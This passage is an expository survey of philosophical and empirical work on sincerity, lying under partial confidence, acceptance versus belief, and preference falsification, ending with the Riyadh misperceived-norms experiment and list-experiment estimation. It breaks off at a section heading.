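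According to the second theory, expressionism, what speakers mean depends on which of their mental states the utterance expresses. (Expressivism is a different theory, about moral language.) Expressionists tend to regard sincerity as the normal case and insincerity as a deliberate departure from it. Unnsteinsson then argues as follows.

1. The employer has not decided to deceive anyone, so she is trying to express her actual attitude to the bathtub.
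2. Her actual attitude is belief, and she is wrong to think that she is only speculating.
3. The sentence can express either attitude equally well.
4. So she expresses the belief. For most expressionists the state that gives an utterance its meaning also makes it sincere, so her implicit belief does both.

The intentionalist argument depends heavily on the chaise longue example. The assistant who buys one has misjudged what his employer wants, but he may not have misunderstood what she meant. Good assistants often act on things their employers have not told them. Unnsteinsson replies that understanding comes in degrees, and that an assistant who grasps both her hidden intention and her self-deception understands the remark better. This is true, but it would also be true if the conviction merely explained why she made the remark.

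The expressionist argument has a gap between its first and last steps. Someone who wants to vote for the most honest candidate, and wrongly thinks that is Smith rather than Jones, still votes for Smith. Similarly, the employer may want to express whatever attitude she has but express a speculation instead, because she is mistaken about her attitude. Unnsteinsson has a good answer if words express the attitude that caused them. If the employer's belief produced her words, she expressed that belief, whatever she thought she was expressing. The argument therefore works best for expressionists who hold this causal view.

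Both sides can agree that the employer is sincere. They disagree about what she communicates and which of her attitudes it has to match, and whether she is sincere depends on both answers together.

| What the remark communicates | If conscious attitudes count | If implicit attitudes count |
|---|---|---|
| A mere suggestion | Sincere | Insincere |
| A firm belief | Insincere | Sincere |

Unnsteinsson's position is in the bottom right. A follower of Stokke who takes the employer at her word would be in the top left. We therefore cannot determine from the example alone which attitude makes speech sincere.

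### How far the argument reaches

Unnsteinsson stresses that his cases are very specific. The sentence must suit both attitudes. A man who says it is raining while unconsciously believing it is dry does not express the hidden belief, because people do not use that sentence to say it is dry. The speaker must also be deceiving herself. If the employer knew what she wanted and phrased it as a suggestion to save face, she would just be hinting. When the words fit only the conscious attitude, Unnsteinsson accepts that speakers can easily express it, even if the attitude consists only of a readiness to ascribe it to themselves.

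The argument therefore doesn't apply to most conflicts between stated and held values. For example, "I value candour" cannot directly express the manager's liking for deference. The argument is more relevant to people who understate how much they care. If the man with the troubled brother says "I suppose somebody ought to look in on him", he might be expressing an idle thought or a firm sense of duty. If he believes it is an idle thought but is already looking for his car keys, he is in the same position as the employer.

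Unnsteinsson thinks Freudian slips, in which a speaker's error seems to reveal a hidden wish, are weak evidence that people express unconscious attitudes. The sounds of words explain most slips at least in part. People who make a speech error are especially likely to produce a familiar word, which helps to explain why someone might say "Osama" when trying to say "Obama". It is still clear whom they meant. Slips also usually involve a word or phrase rather than a whole statement, and people's choice of words can reveal many things they did not mean. Occasionally someone does voice a hidden intention, as when they blurt out "I don't like you" to a friend. But the intention then tends to become conscious, so it no longer competes with a conscious one.

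Another of Unnsteinsson's cases produces a clearer disagreement with Stokke. Gunnvör, an Icelander, implicitly believes in elves. She treats elf-rocks with respect and supports protecting the places where elves are supposed to live, but she scoffs if anyone suggests she is a believer. One night she wants to dance at The Tipsy Elf, which admits only believers. Intending to lie, she tells the gatekeeper, "I believe in elves." On Stokke's account, she is insincere because she consciously thinks she doesn't believe in them. Unnsteinsson concedes the answer may be unclear, and that she may be a bit insincere because she was trying to be. But he thinks his two theories support calling her unintentionally sincere.

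Expressionists can say that Gunnvör expressed a belief she really had. The case is more awkward for intentionalists, because she wants the gatekeeper to believe that she believes in elves, whereas her implicit belief is that elves exist. Saying "Elves exist" would not help, because the gatekeeper already thinks so and only wants to know about her. Unnsteinsson's solution is to treat the remark like a reminder. If I remind you that it is three o'clock without believing it, I am insincere, even though you already know the time. Similarly, Gunnvör draws the gatekeeper's attention to her belief in elves, and she is sincere because she has that belief.

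It seems hard to accept that Gunnvör is sincere. She is in the same position as Sara at the ice-cream factory, so calling her sincere means accepting that someone can set out to lie and be sincere by luck. Unnsteinsson has shown at most that two theories of meaning support this conclusion. A reader who is more confident that Gunnvör is insincere than that the theories are correct can treat the result as a reason to revise them. His argument also leaves out theories that explain meaning by social convention, and he admits that it would be very different if it started from one of those.

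### What sincerity feels like

If sincere and insincere assertions felt different, speakers might be able to tell from the feeling which kind they were making. Gregory argues in *Speaking Sense* that they do feel different. He imagines a meteorologist explaining La Niña to her friend Cameron, who remarks, "This is interesting." In one version Cameron is enjoying the lesson, and in the other he is bored and being polite. Gregory thinks it is clear that Cameron's experience differs between the two, even though his words are the same.

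Gregory acknowledges that the only support for this claim is introspection. He suggests that doubters compare several sincere assertions, such as "snow is white" and "grass is green", and look for something in the experience that stays the same when the sounds change.

Gregory thinks this feeling of sincerity justifies people in ascribing to themselves the beliefs they sincerely assert. The feeling is the same whatever they assert, so they may still have to interpret their own words to know which belief to ascribe. The feeling would explain why people know their own beliefs differently from how they know other people's. I may interpret your words much as I interpret mine, but I don't feel your sincerity.

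Cameron's case cannot show whether the feeling depends on conscious or implicit attitudes, because he knows whether he is bored. In another of Gregory's examples, someone who has been looking at photographs of the Sydney Opera House is asked in a trivia game for the capital of Australia. They answer "Sydney" and it feels sincere, but a moment later they realise they have believed all along that it is Canberra. Gregory counts an assertion as sincere only if the speaker believes it, so the answer was not sincere, and he uses the example to show that the feeling is fallible. The example also suggests that the feeling accompanies what people consciously take to be true, even when their standing belief is different.

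If that is right, the manager will feel sincere when she praises candour, and Gunnvör will feel that she is lying. Unnsteinsson suggests that Gunnvör might instead have a distinctive feeling of telling the truth after a long silence. There is little evidence for either prediction. Even if the feeling follows conscious attitudes, a defender of implicit attitudes can say that people sometimes feel sincere when they are not. Gregory's claim would show that feeling sincere is poor evidence about values for people who are mistaken about their own, who need such evidence most.

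### Standing behind one's words

In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) rejects the assumption that sincerity matters only because it lets us see what other people believe. That assumption makes the dispute seem more important than it may be. The ancient philosopher Plotinus imagined disembodied souls that could see into one another and so did not need speech. If this were all that mattered about sincerity, ordinary conversation would be a poor substitute for seeing into other minds directly. Moran thinks that sincere speakers give their hearers something that even a perfect view of their minds would not.

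He starts with apologies and thanks. Suppose a friend has broken your vase and his face shows that he is sorry. You may know how he feels better than words could tell you, but you still want him to say it. When he does, he acknowledges the remorse, addresses it to you and takes some responsibility for your knowing about it.

Moran applies the same idea to assertion. A woman who tells you that the bridge is closed offers you her word as a reason to believe it. You can ask her what she means and how she knows, and she has accepted responsibility for answering. If you only infer from her behaviour that she believes it is closed, you have to judge for yourself how reliable her belief is. She may not know that she has the belief, so you cannot assume that she could defend it.

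Moran distinguishes a person expressing a belief from a belief showing itself in what the person does. A liar expresses a belief he doesn't have, while his elaborate story may betray his real contempt for his listener. In the first sense, people can express only attitudes they are aware of or are deliberately trying to convey. The sociologist Erving Goffman drew a similar contrast between the expression a person gives and the expression a person gives off.

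This distinction provides a strong reply to Unnsteinsson. The employer gives a suggestion but gives off a conviction. Her assistant may be wise to act on the conviction, but if he asked her to justify spending so much on a bathtub, she would say it was only an idea. She has not put the belief forward, so he cannot hold her to it. Unnsteinsson says that people who make slips can reveal things without meaning them, so he needs a better explanation of why the employer is different.

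Moran agrees with Mellor that a sincere speaker presents himself as he takes himself to be, even if he is mistaken about his own mind. Suppose a man has repressed the belief that he is a coward. If he says for reasons of his own that he is a coward, Moran thinks he does not speak sincerely, although he says what he actually believes. Moran recalls a Matthew Arnold poem that describes "what we think we feel" as a shallow stream above a deeper current of real feeling. He thinks sincere speech expresses what we think we feel, so in this respect it guarantees less than a view into the speaker's mind would.

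His example of a student who doesn't believe his own exam answer shows that speakers can also make assertions without offering anyone their word. When the student writes that disputes over federal authority divided North and South for reasons independent of the extension of slavery, he is only showing the teacher that he has understood the lectures. Moran makes a similar point about debates and proofs. Someone who follows a proof accepts its conclusion because of the reasoning, whatever the person explaining it believes.

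Moran calls the student's exam answers insincere, but his own view of why sincerity matters suggests that this is the wrong word. The student takes responsibility for a claim about what the lectures said, which he believes, but he does not vouch for their account of the war. Eriksson observes that a classmate who believed the lectures would have written the same answers even if he hadn't, so the classmate's beliefs about the war are not his reason for writing them. This supports Eriksson's view that the question of sincerity doesn't arise in the exam, and the same goes for the civil servant who explains a minister's priorities.

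Unlike the student, the manager invites someone to rely on her words when she tells a recruit that she values candour. He may risk criticising her plans as a result, and he can hold her to what she said whether or not she values candour. This is an advantage of Moran's view, because stating a value often matters to other people for what it entitles them to expect.

But Moran's view also depends on an assumption about self-knowledge. He says that if people were typically wrong about their own beliefs, we would probably not have the practice of telling each other things. People may well know their values less reliably than their beliefs about things like bridges and trains. If so, a sincere statement of values lets the hearer hold the speaker to account, but gives the hearer less reason to think the statement is true.

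### Four concepts of sincerity

Eriksson thinks that philosophers disagree about such speakers because they use different concepts of sincerity, of which he distinguishes four. The table applies these concepts to the manager and to a job applicant at an animal charity. The applicant thinks he doesn't care about animals and says he does only to get the job, but in fact he cares about them a good deal. In the table, each statement is taken to express the valuing itself, not just a belief about it.

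| Concept | What it requires | The manager | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | The speaker has the state that the words express | Not sincere | Sincere |
| Spontaneity | The speaker talks openly, without holding back or adjusting the content | Sincere, if she speaks unguardedly | Not sincere |
| Presenting oneself as one takes oneself to be | The speaker believes she has the state that she takes the words to express | Sincere | Not sincere |
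| Communicative virtue | The speaker also wants to inform the hearer, does not want to mislead, and has adequate grounds | Not sincere, if her record gives her reason to doubt herself | Not sincere |

If sincerity means showing one's actual values, people who do not know their own values can be insincere in good faith, and they cannot discover this by examining their intentions. Knowing that a speaker was sincere in this sense would tell a listener what the speaker values, but the listener would usually need to know those values already to be sure the speaker was sincere.

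Spontaneity is limited evidence of sincerity. Eriksson points out that compulsive liars and people who deceive themselves may spontaneously assert things they do not believe. He adds that Bernard Williams, from whom he takes the idea of spontaneity, would probably deny that these assertions are sincere. An unguarded remark about one's values is therefore a useful sign that the speaker isn't trying to make an impression, but it may only reveal a self-image the speaker hasn't examined.

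If sincerity is presenting oneself as one takes oneself to be, people can speak sincerely about their values without knowing what they are. Stokke's and Moran's accounts are closest to this concept, while Unnsteinsson's is closer to sincerity as showing. Eriksson could say that each side is right about a different concept. Part of the dispute would remain, because Stokke and Unnsteinsson could agree on what "sincere" means and still disagree about whether the employer asserted that Peg should have a bathtub or only suggested it.

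If sincerity is understood as a communicative virtue, some kinds of ignorance count as failures of sincerity. The man who says that relatives do not matter much to him has years of evidence to the contrary, though nobody has pointed it out. Eriksson allows that the justification a speaker needs may vary with the circumstances and with the relation between speaker and hearer. A colleague making conversation is not relying on the answer, so the man probably needs no further justification for his casual denial. If his brother asked, "Can I count on you?", the man would need to consider that evidence before answering.

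## Can one sincerely assert a view one only partly holds?

A person can look hard at the evidence about himself and still be unsure. When his brother asks "Can I count on you?", the man who has made many long drives might conclude only that he would probably come again. If he answers with a plain "Yes", he expresses more confidence than he has. People can also argue for a view or act on it without believing it, as the civil servant does with the minister's priorities.

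### How much doubt makes a statement a lie?

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a proposition a credence and measure it from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 means the person is certain the proposition is true, 0 means they are certain it is false, and 0.5 means they think either is equally likely. The traditional definition of lying leaves out these degrees and requires only that liars believe what they say is false.

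In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili objects with the example of George, a political leader who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. George is 75 per cent confident that it has none. He seems to be lying, but he doesn't quite believe that his statement is false. A defender of the tradition could read "believes" more loosely, but would then have to say how much doubt is enough for lying, which the definition was supposed to specify.

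Marsili considers two revised conditions for lying from the philosopher Thomas Carson. The stronger one requires liars to believe that their statement is at least probably false. George meets this condition, but he might not if his confidence that Iraq has no weapons fell to 60 per cent, because "probably" may be too strong a word for what he would then think. Yet it is hard to see why he would no longer be lying. The weaker condition requires only that liars do not believe what they say, and it counts too many statements as lies. Marsili (2017), in *You don't say!*, describes a politician, Nick, who tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. Nick doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for, so he has no idea whether this is true. Harry Frankfurt calls such talk "bullshit", and Marsili thinks it is misleading but not a lie.

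Marsili's own proposal, the comparative insincerity condition, is that liars must be more confident that their statement is false than that it is true. George meets this condition at both 75 and 60 per cent, and Nick does not meet it. The condition seems right about lying, but it would be odd to call Nick's statement of his party's values sincere. Speakers who are not lying by Marsili's condition may still misrepresent their own minds.

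Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, thinks a definition of lying should explain why liars are to blame. In Krauss's view, they are to blame because they expect anyone who trusts them to end up with a less accurate credence, which makes that person less likely to get what that person wants. Someone who says it will stay dry while 60 per cent confident of rain imposes the same kind of risk as someone who says so while sure of rain, but less of it. Krauss compares a definition of lying that covers only the speaker who is sure to a definition of theft that covers only property worth $100 or more.

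Krauss therefore replaces the belief condition with a "worse-off requirement". By the speaker's own lights, a hearer who trusted her would become less accurate about the proposition she asserts. Krauss does not tie this to one measure of accuracy, but a common measure, the Brier score, makes it easy to apply. The score penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the speaker's credence is *c* and the hearer's is *x*, the penalty she expects the hearer to suffer is

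*c*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *c*)*x*² = (*x* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*).

The last term does not depend on what the hearer thinks, so the speaker expects to leave the hearer worse off exactly when she expects the hearer's credence to move further from her own.

### A speaker who is 60 per cent confident

Suppose a woman is 60 per cent confident that the village pharmacy opens on Sundays. A visitor who has no idea asks her, and she says, "It opens on Sundays." By Marsili's condition she is not lying, because she thinks this is more likely true than false. But if she expects the visitor's credence to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap between it and her own will grow from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected penalty then rises by 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, so she meets Krauss's requirement.

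If she says "It probably opens on Sundays", she overstates her confidence less, or not at all. Marsili assumes for the sake of argument that "probably" expresses a credence of 0.75. A visitor who adopted that credence would still end up slightly further from her own credence than before, but one who moved only to 0.65 would end up closer.

| What a liar must think | "It opens on Sundays" | "It probably opens on Sundays" |
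|---|---|---|
| The statement is false (the traditional condition) | Not met | Not met |
| The statement is at least probably false (Carson's strong condition) | Not met | Not met |
| No belief that the statement is true (Carson's weak condition) | Met only if belief takes more than 60 per cent confidence | Not met, if "probably" means "more likely than not" |
| The statement is more likely false than true (Marsili) | Not met | Not met |
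| A trusting hearer would be worse off (Krauss) | Met if the visitor moves from 0.5 to 0.9 | Met if the visitor moves to 0.75, not if to 0.65 |

Krauss objects to Marsili's condition for lying with the example of a speaker who has a credence of 0.51 in what she says but whose statement moves an undecided audience to 0.8. Krauss thinks this speaker is to blame for the same reason as a liar, although she does not count as one under Marsili's condition.

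Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, replies that Krauss's requirement gives the wrong result in much simpler cases. Suppose the woman is certain that the pharmacy opens on Sundays but tells a man that it is closed, and he is already certain that it is. She is obviously lying, but she does not expect to leave him worse off, because she does not expect his credence to change. Now suppose that she and the visitor are both 80 per cent confident that it opens on Sundays. If she tells him that it does and expects him to become slightly surer, she expects to leave him worse off, even though she is trying to tell the truth.

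Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, a response to Krauss, treats the 0.51 speaker as a borderline case about which nobody's intuitions are firm. Marsili also suggests that people can be blamed for two things. Lying breaches a norm of sincerity, and the breach is more severe the surer the speaker is that the statement is false. Deceiving people is a further wrong, and a measure like Krauss's suits it better. This division works well for the woman's flat answer. She has not lied to the visitor, but he could fairly complain if he walked two miles to a closed pharmacy because she had sounded so sure. If she had wanted him to be surer than she was, she would have come close to what *Lying, more or less*, by Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, calls partial lying, which is asserting, in order to deceive, something one partly believes to be false.

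### What do plain statements and hedges convey?

The visitor's complaint assumes that a flat statement conveys high confidence. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, deny that it generally does. In one of their examples, John is bringing takeaway to dinner. Liam thinks it is 55 per cent likely to be Indian, 25 per cent Chinese, 15 per cent Thai and 5 per cent Italian. When asked what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." This answer sounds natural. A listener could fairly report that Liam *thinks* John will bring Indian, but not that Liam is *certain* of it.

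Mandelkern and Dorst conclude that the basic rule of assertion is to say what you believe, and that belief often requires little confidence. If they are right, the woman's unqualified answer can be fully sincere. They accept that standards vary with the setting, and many of their examples concern the future, where nobody expects certainty. A visitor holding a prescription may reasonably expect more confidence from a local resident than Liam's friends expect from him.

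The philosopher Timothy Williamson's lottery example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to support a stricter rule. After the draw, a speaker who has not seen the result tells a ticket-holder "Your ticket did not win", relying only on the odds. This seems wrong however long the odds are, and Williamson concludes that people should assert only what they know. Yet Mandelkern and Dorst find it perfectly natural to tell a friend who is counting on a jackpot, "You're not going to win the lottery!" The difference is probably that after the draw, the ticket-holder will assume the speaker has seen the result. But Williamson's example concerns whether the speaker has good enough grounds for her claim, and she may lack them while still saying what she thinks.

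"Probably" need not stand for a fixed number. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine a five-way election in which Joe has a 45 per cent chance of winning and his nearest rival has 25 per cent. Asked who will win, people can naturally answer "Probably Joe", which gives their best guess even though he is more likely to lose. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk argues that a hedge reduces the responsibility a speaker takes on and changes which attitudes the hearer is entitled to form.

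This helps explain why people mind exaggeration more than caution. Suppose George is 75 per cent confident that Iraq *does* have the weapons. "Certainly it has" overstates his confidence by about as much as "Perhaps it has" understates it, but the first seems more insincere. Marsili thinks this is because "certainly" commits George more strongly to the claim, which makes the breach more serious. A weak enough hedge may leave no commitment at all, as when someone says "Perhaps tomorrow I will buy you an elephant" without thereby promising to buy one.

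Hedging a statement about one's values is more complicated, because people can be unsure whether they hold a value or can hold it only to some extent. Marsili's 2017 thesis distinguishes being unsure whether a statement is true from being sure that it is only partly true. In the thesis's example, Mickey knows that Donald is almost completely bald but tells Daisy that he is not bald. Adding "probably" would not make this statement more honest, because Mickey is sure about Donald's hair. Similarly, a woman who knows that she cares a little about thrift should say that she values it "somewhat". "Probably" is honest for the man whose brother wants to count on him, because he is unsure about himself.

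### Acting on a view without believing it

Some decisions require a person to treat a probable claim as settled. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, William Alston gives the example of the captain of an American football defence who thinks the other side will most likely run the ball up the middle. He is not sure, but he has to put his players somewhere, so he takes it as settled and lines them up accordingly. Alston says that the captain accepts this proposition without flatly believing it.

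Alston took the distinction mainly from L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Cohen defines belief that *p* as a disposition to feel it true that *p* when one considers the matter, and acceptance that *p* as a policy of using *p* as a premise when deciding what to think or do. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary and does not come in degrees. People who accept a set of premises are also committed to any conclusion they can see follows from them, whereas someone can believe the premises and find the conclusion incredible.

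Alston thinks Cohen defines belief too narrowly, because people who believe something also tend to reason from it, act on it and feel surprised if it turns out false. Acceptance brings most of the same tendencies. The main one it lacks is the tendency to feel that the proposition is true. Alston notes that writers such as Aquinas and Locke sometimes used "assent" for the mental act of accepting, but people can accept something in Cohen's sense without assenting to it, if assent means consciously taking it to be true.

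Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept, and whether assertions in general express belief or acceptance. A juror may feel sure that the defendant is guilty but find the evidence too weak, and vote to acquit. This vote is sincere because the juror's task is to judge what has been proved.

Lawyers are in a similar position. The Transparency Project, a British legal education charity, says it is a misunderstanding to think that believing the client is part of a lawyer's job. When a defence lawyer tells the court "My client was at home that night", she accepts this for the purposes of the trial. Bratman (1992) argues that it can be reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and that doing so is not mere pretence. The lawyer can therefore argue from the alibi while privately doubting it. Her statement in court is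 not insincere, because everyone there knows that she speaks for her client. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid trial lawyers to give a personal opinion on whether an accused person is guilty. If she told a friend over dinner that the man was innocent, she would be speaking for herself and would need to believe it to be sincere. Partisans may also speak for their side when they answer a survey, but researchers have no similar rule to help them tell when this is happening.

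It is less clear whom a teacher speaks for. Jennifer Lackey describes Stella, who teaches nine- and ten-year-olds and believes in creationism because of her religious faith. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it. Lackey thinks Stella speaks properly, and concludes that speakers need not believe what they assert, as long as it would be reasonable for them to believe it.

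Lackey's case is persuasive about what Stella ought to say, but less so about whether she is sincere. Stella could sincerely tell the children that the evidence best supports evolution, because she assents to that, but she does not assent to what she actually says. Moran's exam student has a listener who knows the student may only be repeating the course, while Stella's pupils probably assume she is telling them what she thinks. Older students might understand that she speaks for the curriculum. If a child asked whether she believed it and she said yes, she would be lying.

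### Publishing without belief

Philosophers often defend positions they are not sure of. Alston imagines a philosopher who weighs the arguments about free will and concludes that they favour libertarianism, the view that people have a freedom incompatible with determinism. She announces this as her position and answers objections to it. But she is too impressed by the opposing arguments to believe it in the way she believes that she is sitting at her computer.

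Alexandra Plakias argues in "Publishing Without Belief" (2019) that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one does not believe. The quality of an argument does not depend on what its author thinks of it, and readers can check the steps for themselves. She also thinks the practice may benefit the field, for instance by giving a neglected position a proper defence even if nobody currently believes it.

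Zach Barnett takes the worry about sincerity more seriously. If equally capable philosophers disagree with you about a controversial question, you may have good reason not to believe your own answer. Philosophers who defend their answers anyway then seem to be either irrational or insincere. Barnett proposes that they set aside the fact that others disagree and defend the view that their own reasoning then supports. A philosopher who does this is sincerely reporting how the arguments strike her, without claiming that her view is probably true.

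Will Fleisher proposes that when researchers assert their theories, they express an attitude of committed advocacy. He calls this attitude "endorsement", but he doesn't mean approving of a motive or value as one's own. On his view, researchers may assert claims without believing them when they advance them as advocates, but they must believe what they offer as evidence, such as experimental results, because colleagues will build on those results without repeating the work.

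Among the critics, Wesley Buckwalter argues that researchers should believe certain claims they publish. Readers often take published claims on trust, particularly outside their own fields, where they cannot check the arguments. Another objection is that an author who does not believe her conclusion because she has noticed a weak step, and who conceals that weakness, withholds something readers would want to know. Plakias could answer that referees and opponents exist to find such weaknesses, but the author has already found this one. This objection has little force against Barnett's philosopher, whose doubts come from a disagreement that all her readers know about.

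Much of the difficulty disappears once we notice that a philosopher can believe a theory is the best available without believing it is true. With five serious rivals, the best theory might have only a 30 per cent chance of being right. She can say what she thinks by writing "This is the most promising account". If she states the theory as fact instead, she relies on her colleagues to know that in a philosophy journal this may mean only that she thinks it is the best available, which a newspaper reader might not know.

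Sometimes the setting makes clear that a speaker is not fully committed to what he says. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine a game-show contestant who says he knows only that the Seven Years' War began in the 1700s. When the host insists on an answer, he says, "The war started in 1760." He does not believe this, and may not even think 1760 is the most likely year, but he misleads nobody. Mandelkern and Dorst answer the objection that he is guessing, not asserting, by saying that nobody has found a way to separate the two without assuming in advance that assertion has stricter rules.

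### Lies that everyone can see through

In *The Godfather Part II*, Frank Pentangeli has given a written statement that he knew the Mafia boss Michael Corleone, but when he has to testify, he says, "I never knew no godfather." Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie, because everyone present knows that it is false and knows that the others know.

According to Stokke, Pentangeli proposes to make it common ground that he never knew the godfather, but he is not trying to deceive anyone about this. A claim becomes common ground when the people present accept it for the purposes of the proceedings. If they accept this one, even without believing it, Corleone escapes and Pentangeli's family is safe from retaliation.

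A review of Stokke's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews supports this explanation with the example of Israel's nuclear weapons. Even if everyone knows Israel has them, denying it may be rational, because an official admission could increase pressure on Israel to comply with treaties. But the reviewer doubts that bald-faced lies are ever completely free of deception. Pentangeli's denial may make someone wonder whether his written statement was sincere, and Israel's may make one country unsure what the others know.

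A speaker can assert something he does not believe without wanting to deceive anyone. In an example from Krstić (2021), Pinocchio tells the police something he knows is false so that they will see his nose grow and work out the truth.

Pentangeli and the defence lawyer both want a court or committee to accept something they may not believe. The lawyer is not lying, because she speaks for her client. Pentangeli is lying, even though his audience can tell that his denial is false, because by testifying he presents it as his own account of what he remembers.

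The same thing can happen in less formal settings. At a party meeting where every member privately thinks the leader is incompetent, one of them may say that the leader has the members' full confidence. Nobody believes him, and he does not expect them to. But if nobody objects, the secretary records the statement in the minutes, and the members have to act as if it were true until one of them is willing to reopen the question.

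## When do people state views they do not hold, or hide views they do?

Asked about their leader individually and in confidence, most members of that party would probably say something different. The economist Timur Kuran calls what they do at the meeting preference falsification. In his definitions, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, a person's public preference is the one they convey to others, and their private preference is the one they would express without social pressure. People falsify their preferences when they choose a public one that differs from the private one.

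Social pressure can also make people keep quiet. Morales and Samahita distinguish voicing an opinion that differs from one's private view from voicing no opinion. A Muscovite who praises the purges says something he does not assent to, but one who never mentions them has asserted nothing that could be insincere. But if the chairman asks for objections and nobody speaks, the members' silence conveys support for the leader, and Kuran's definition seems to cover that too.

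Kuran defines a private preference by what someone would say if it were safe to speak, so it is still a kind of stated value. A man who drives four hours to help his brother might tell an anonymous pollster that relatives don't matter much to him. Removing social pressure reveals what people hide from others, but not values they haven't noticed in themselves.

### How a population can misjudge itself

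People see one another's public preferences but not their private ones. If most opponents of a policy hide their opposition, each of them sees wide support for it and concludes that few others share their view. This makes speaking out look more dangerous, so they stay quiet, and their silence misleads everyone else. Researchers call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one.

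Suppose the party has ten members, all of whom want the leader to go, but each will object only after hearing enough others do so. The first and second members each need to hear one objection, the third needs two, the fourth needs three, and so on up to nine for the tenth. Nobody speaks, because nobody will go first. If the first member then loses her fear and objects without waiting, the second joins her, which is enough for the third, and soon all ten have objected. Nobody's opinion of the leader has changed, but anyone judging by the previous meeting would have expected another unanimous vote of confidence.

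Kuran used this kind of reasoning in *Now out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments, which misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. The explanation fits the suddenness of the revolutions well, but it is hard to test afterwards because people who have just watched a regime fall have a good reason to say they always opposed it.

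### An experiment with husbands in Riyadh

People's private opinions are easier to study while the pressure to hide them is still there. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied such opinions in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives took a job. In October 2017, they recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended in groups of about 30 from the same area, and each knew about half of the others in his group on average.

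The men answered an anonymous survey on their phones, and 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers also asked them to guess how many of the others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men how their group had actually answered. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

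| Outcome | Men who did not see the group's answers | Men who saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three probably aren't. Learning what their neighbours thought was enough to change what some of the men did, even though nobody had given them a new argument for women's employment. Among men who had not overestimated the others' support, sign-ups rose from 21 to 34 per cent. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups did not rise, as one would expect if the men had been worrying about their neighbours' opinions. However, the second group was small, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

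The later results are less secure, because they rely on what husbands said about their wives and leave out about a quarter of the original men. Bursztyn and colleagues also tested the idea with about 300 women who were looking for survey work. The women could make calls from home or earn 20 per cent more by interviewing people in shopping malls. Of those who received no information about men's views, 18 per cent chose the malls. Telling women how many young married men supported women working raised this share by 15 percentage points.

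The experiment is strong evidence that Saudi men misjudged one another, but it doesn't show that they lied to each other. They may have avoided the subject. In a later survey of 703 married men, 59 per cent said it rarely or very rarely came up among their male friends and relatives. Men who very rarely discussed it underestimated support by an average of 40 percentage points, compared with 4 points for those who discussed it very often. Talking may correct people's mistakes, or men who expect disapproval may avoid talking.

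It is also easy to agree that women should be *allowed* to work. A man might agree and still want his own wife to stay at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women's employment. Their answers followed a markedly different pattern on questions about how women's employment affects the family, so the misjudgement may not extend to every opinion about working women.

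In an experiment, Braghieri (2024) found that concern for their image led college students in California to express different views on sensitive issues in public than in private (*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*). According to Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, the students' public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than their private ones. This is closer to what Kuran described, because the students stated views rather than just keeping quiet.

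### Estimating a hidden view with a list

Even in an anonymous survey, some of the Saudi men might have claimed to support women working outside the home because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without asking any of them whether they do.

Researchers surveyed about 1,500 married men across one country and showed half of them three statements about the labour market, such as that the minimum wage should stay at its current level. The other half saw the same three statements and a fourth, that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man reported only how many statements he agreed with, not which ones.

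Suppose the men shown three statements agreed with 1.9 of them on average, and the men shown four agreed with 2.7. Each man got his list at random, so both groups should hold much the same views on the three shared statements. The extra 0.8 must then come from the fourth statement. Each man who agrees with it adds one to his count, so about 80 per cent of the men must agree with it.

I made-up averages aside, 80 per cent is the estimate that Bursztyn and colleagues obtained.

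When the researchers put the statement directly to the men who had seen only three, 82 per cent agreed. The two figures are so close that few of the men can have been pretending to support women's work.

The method is imprecise, however, because the men's views on the other statements add noise. In the example, if the counts on the shorter list had a standard deviation of 0.8 and views on women's work were unrelated to the rest, 750 men in each group would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Asking 750 men directly would give a margin of about 3 points. The researchers could therefore use the list method to rule out widespread pretence, but not pretence by one man in twenty.

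The list can also fail to hide a person's view. A man who agrees with none of the four statements has to answer "none", which reveals that he opposes women working. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing statements that rarely appeal to the same people, so that nearly everyone agrees with some but not all of them. If the sensitive statement stands out, respondents may guess the purpose of the list, and if the others are too similar to it, they may bring to mind considerations that change people's answers.

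A list experiment estimates only what share of a group holds a view, so even a perfect one can't show whether a particular person holds it. It also protects people only from the judgement of others. Someone who has misread his own values will still report the wrong number of statements he agrees with, even when his answers are private.

### Choosing the smaller crowd

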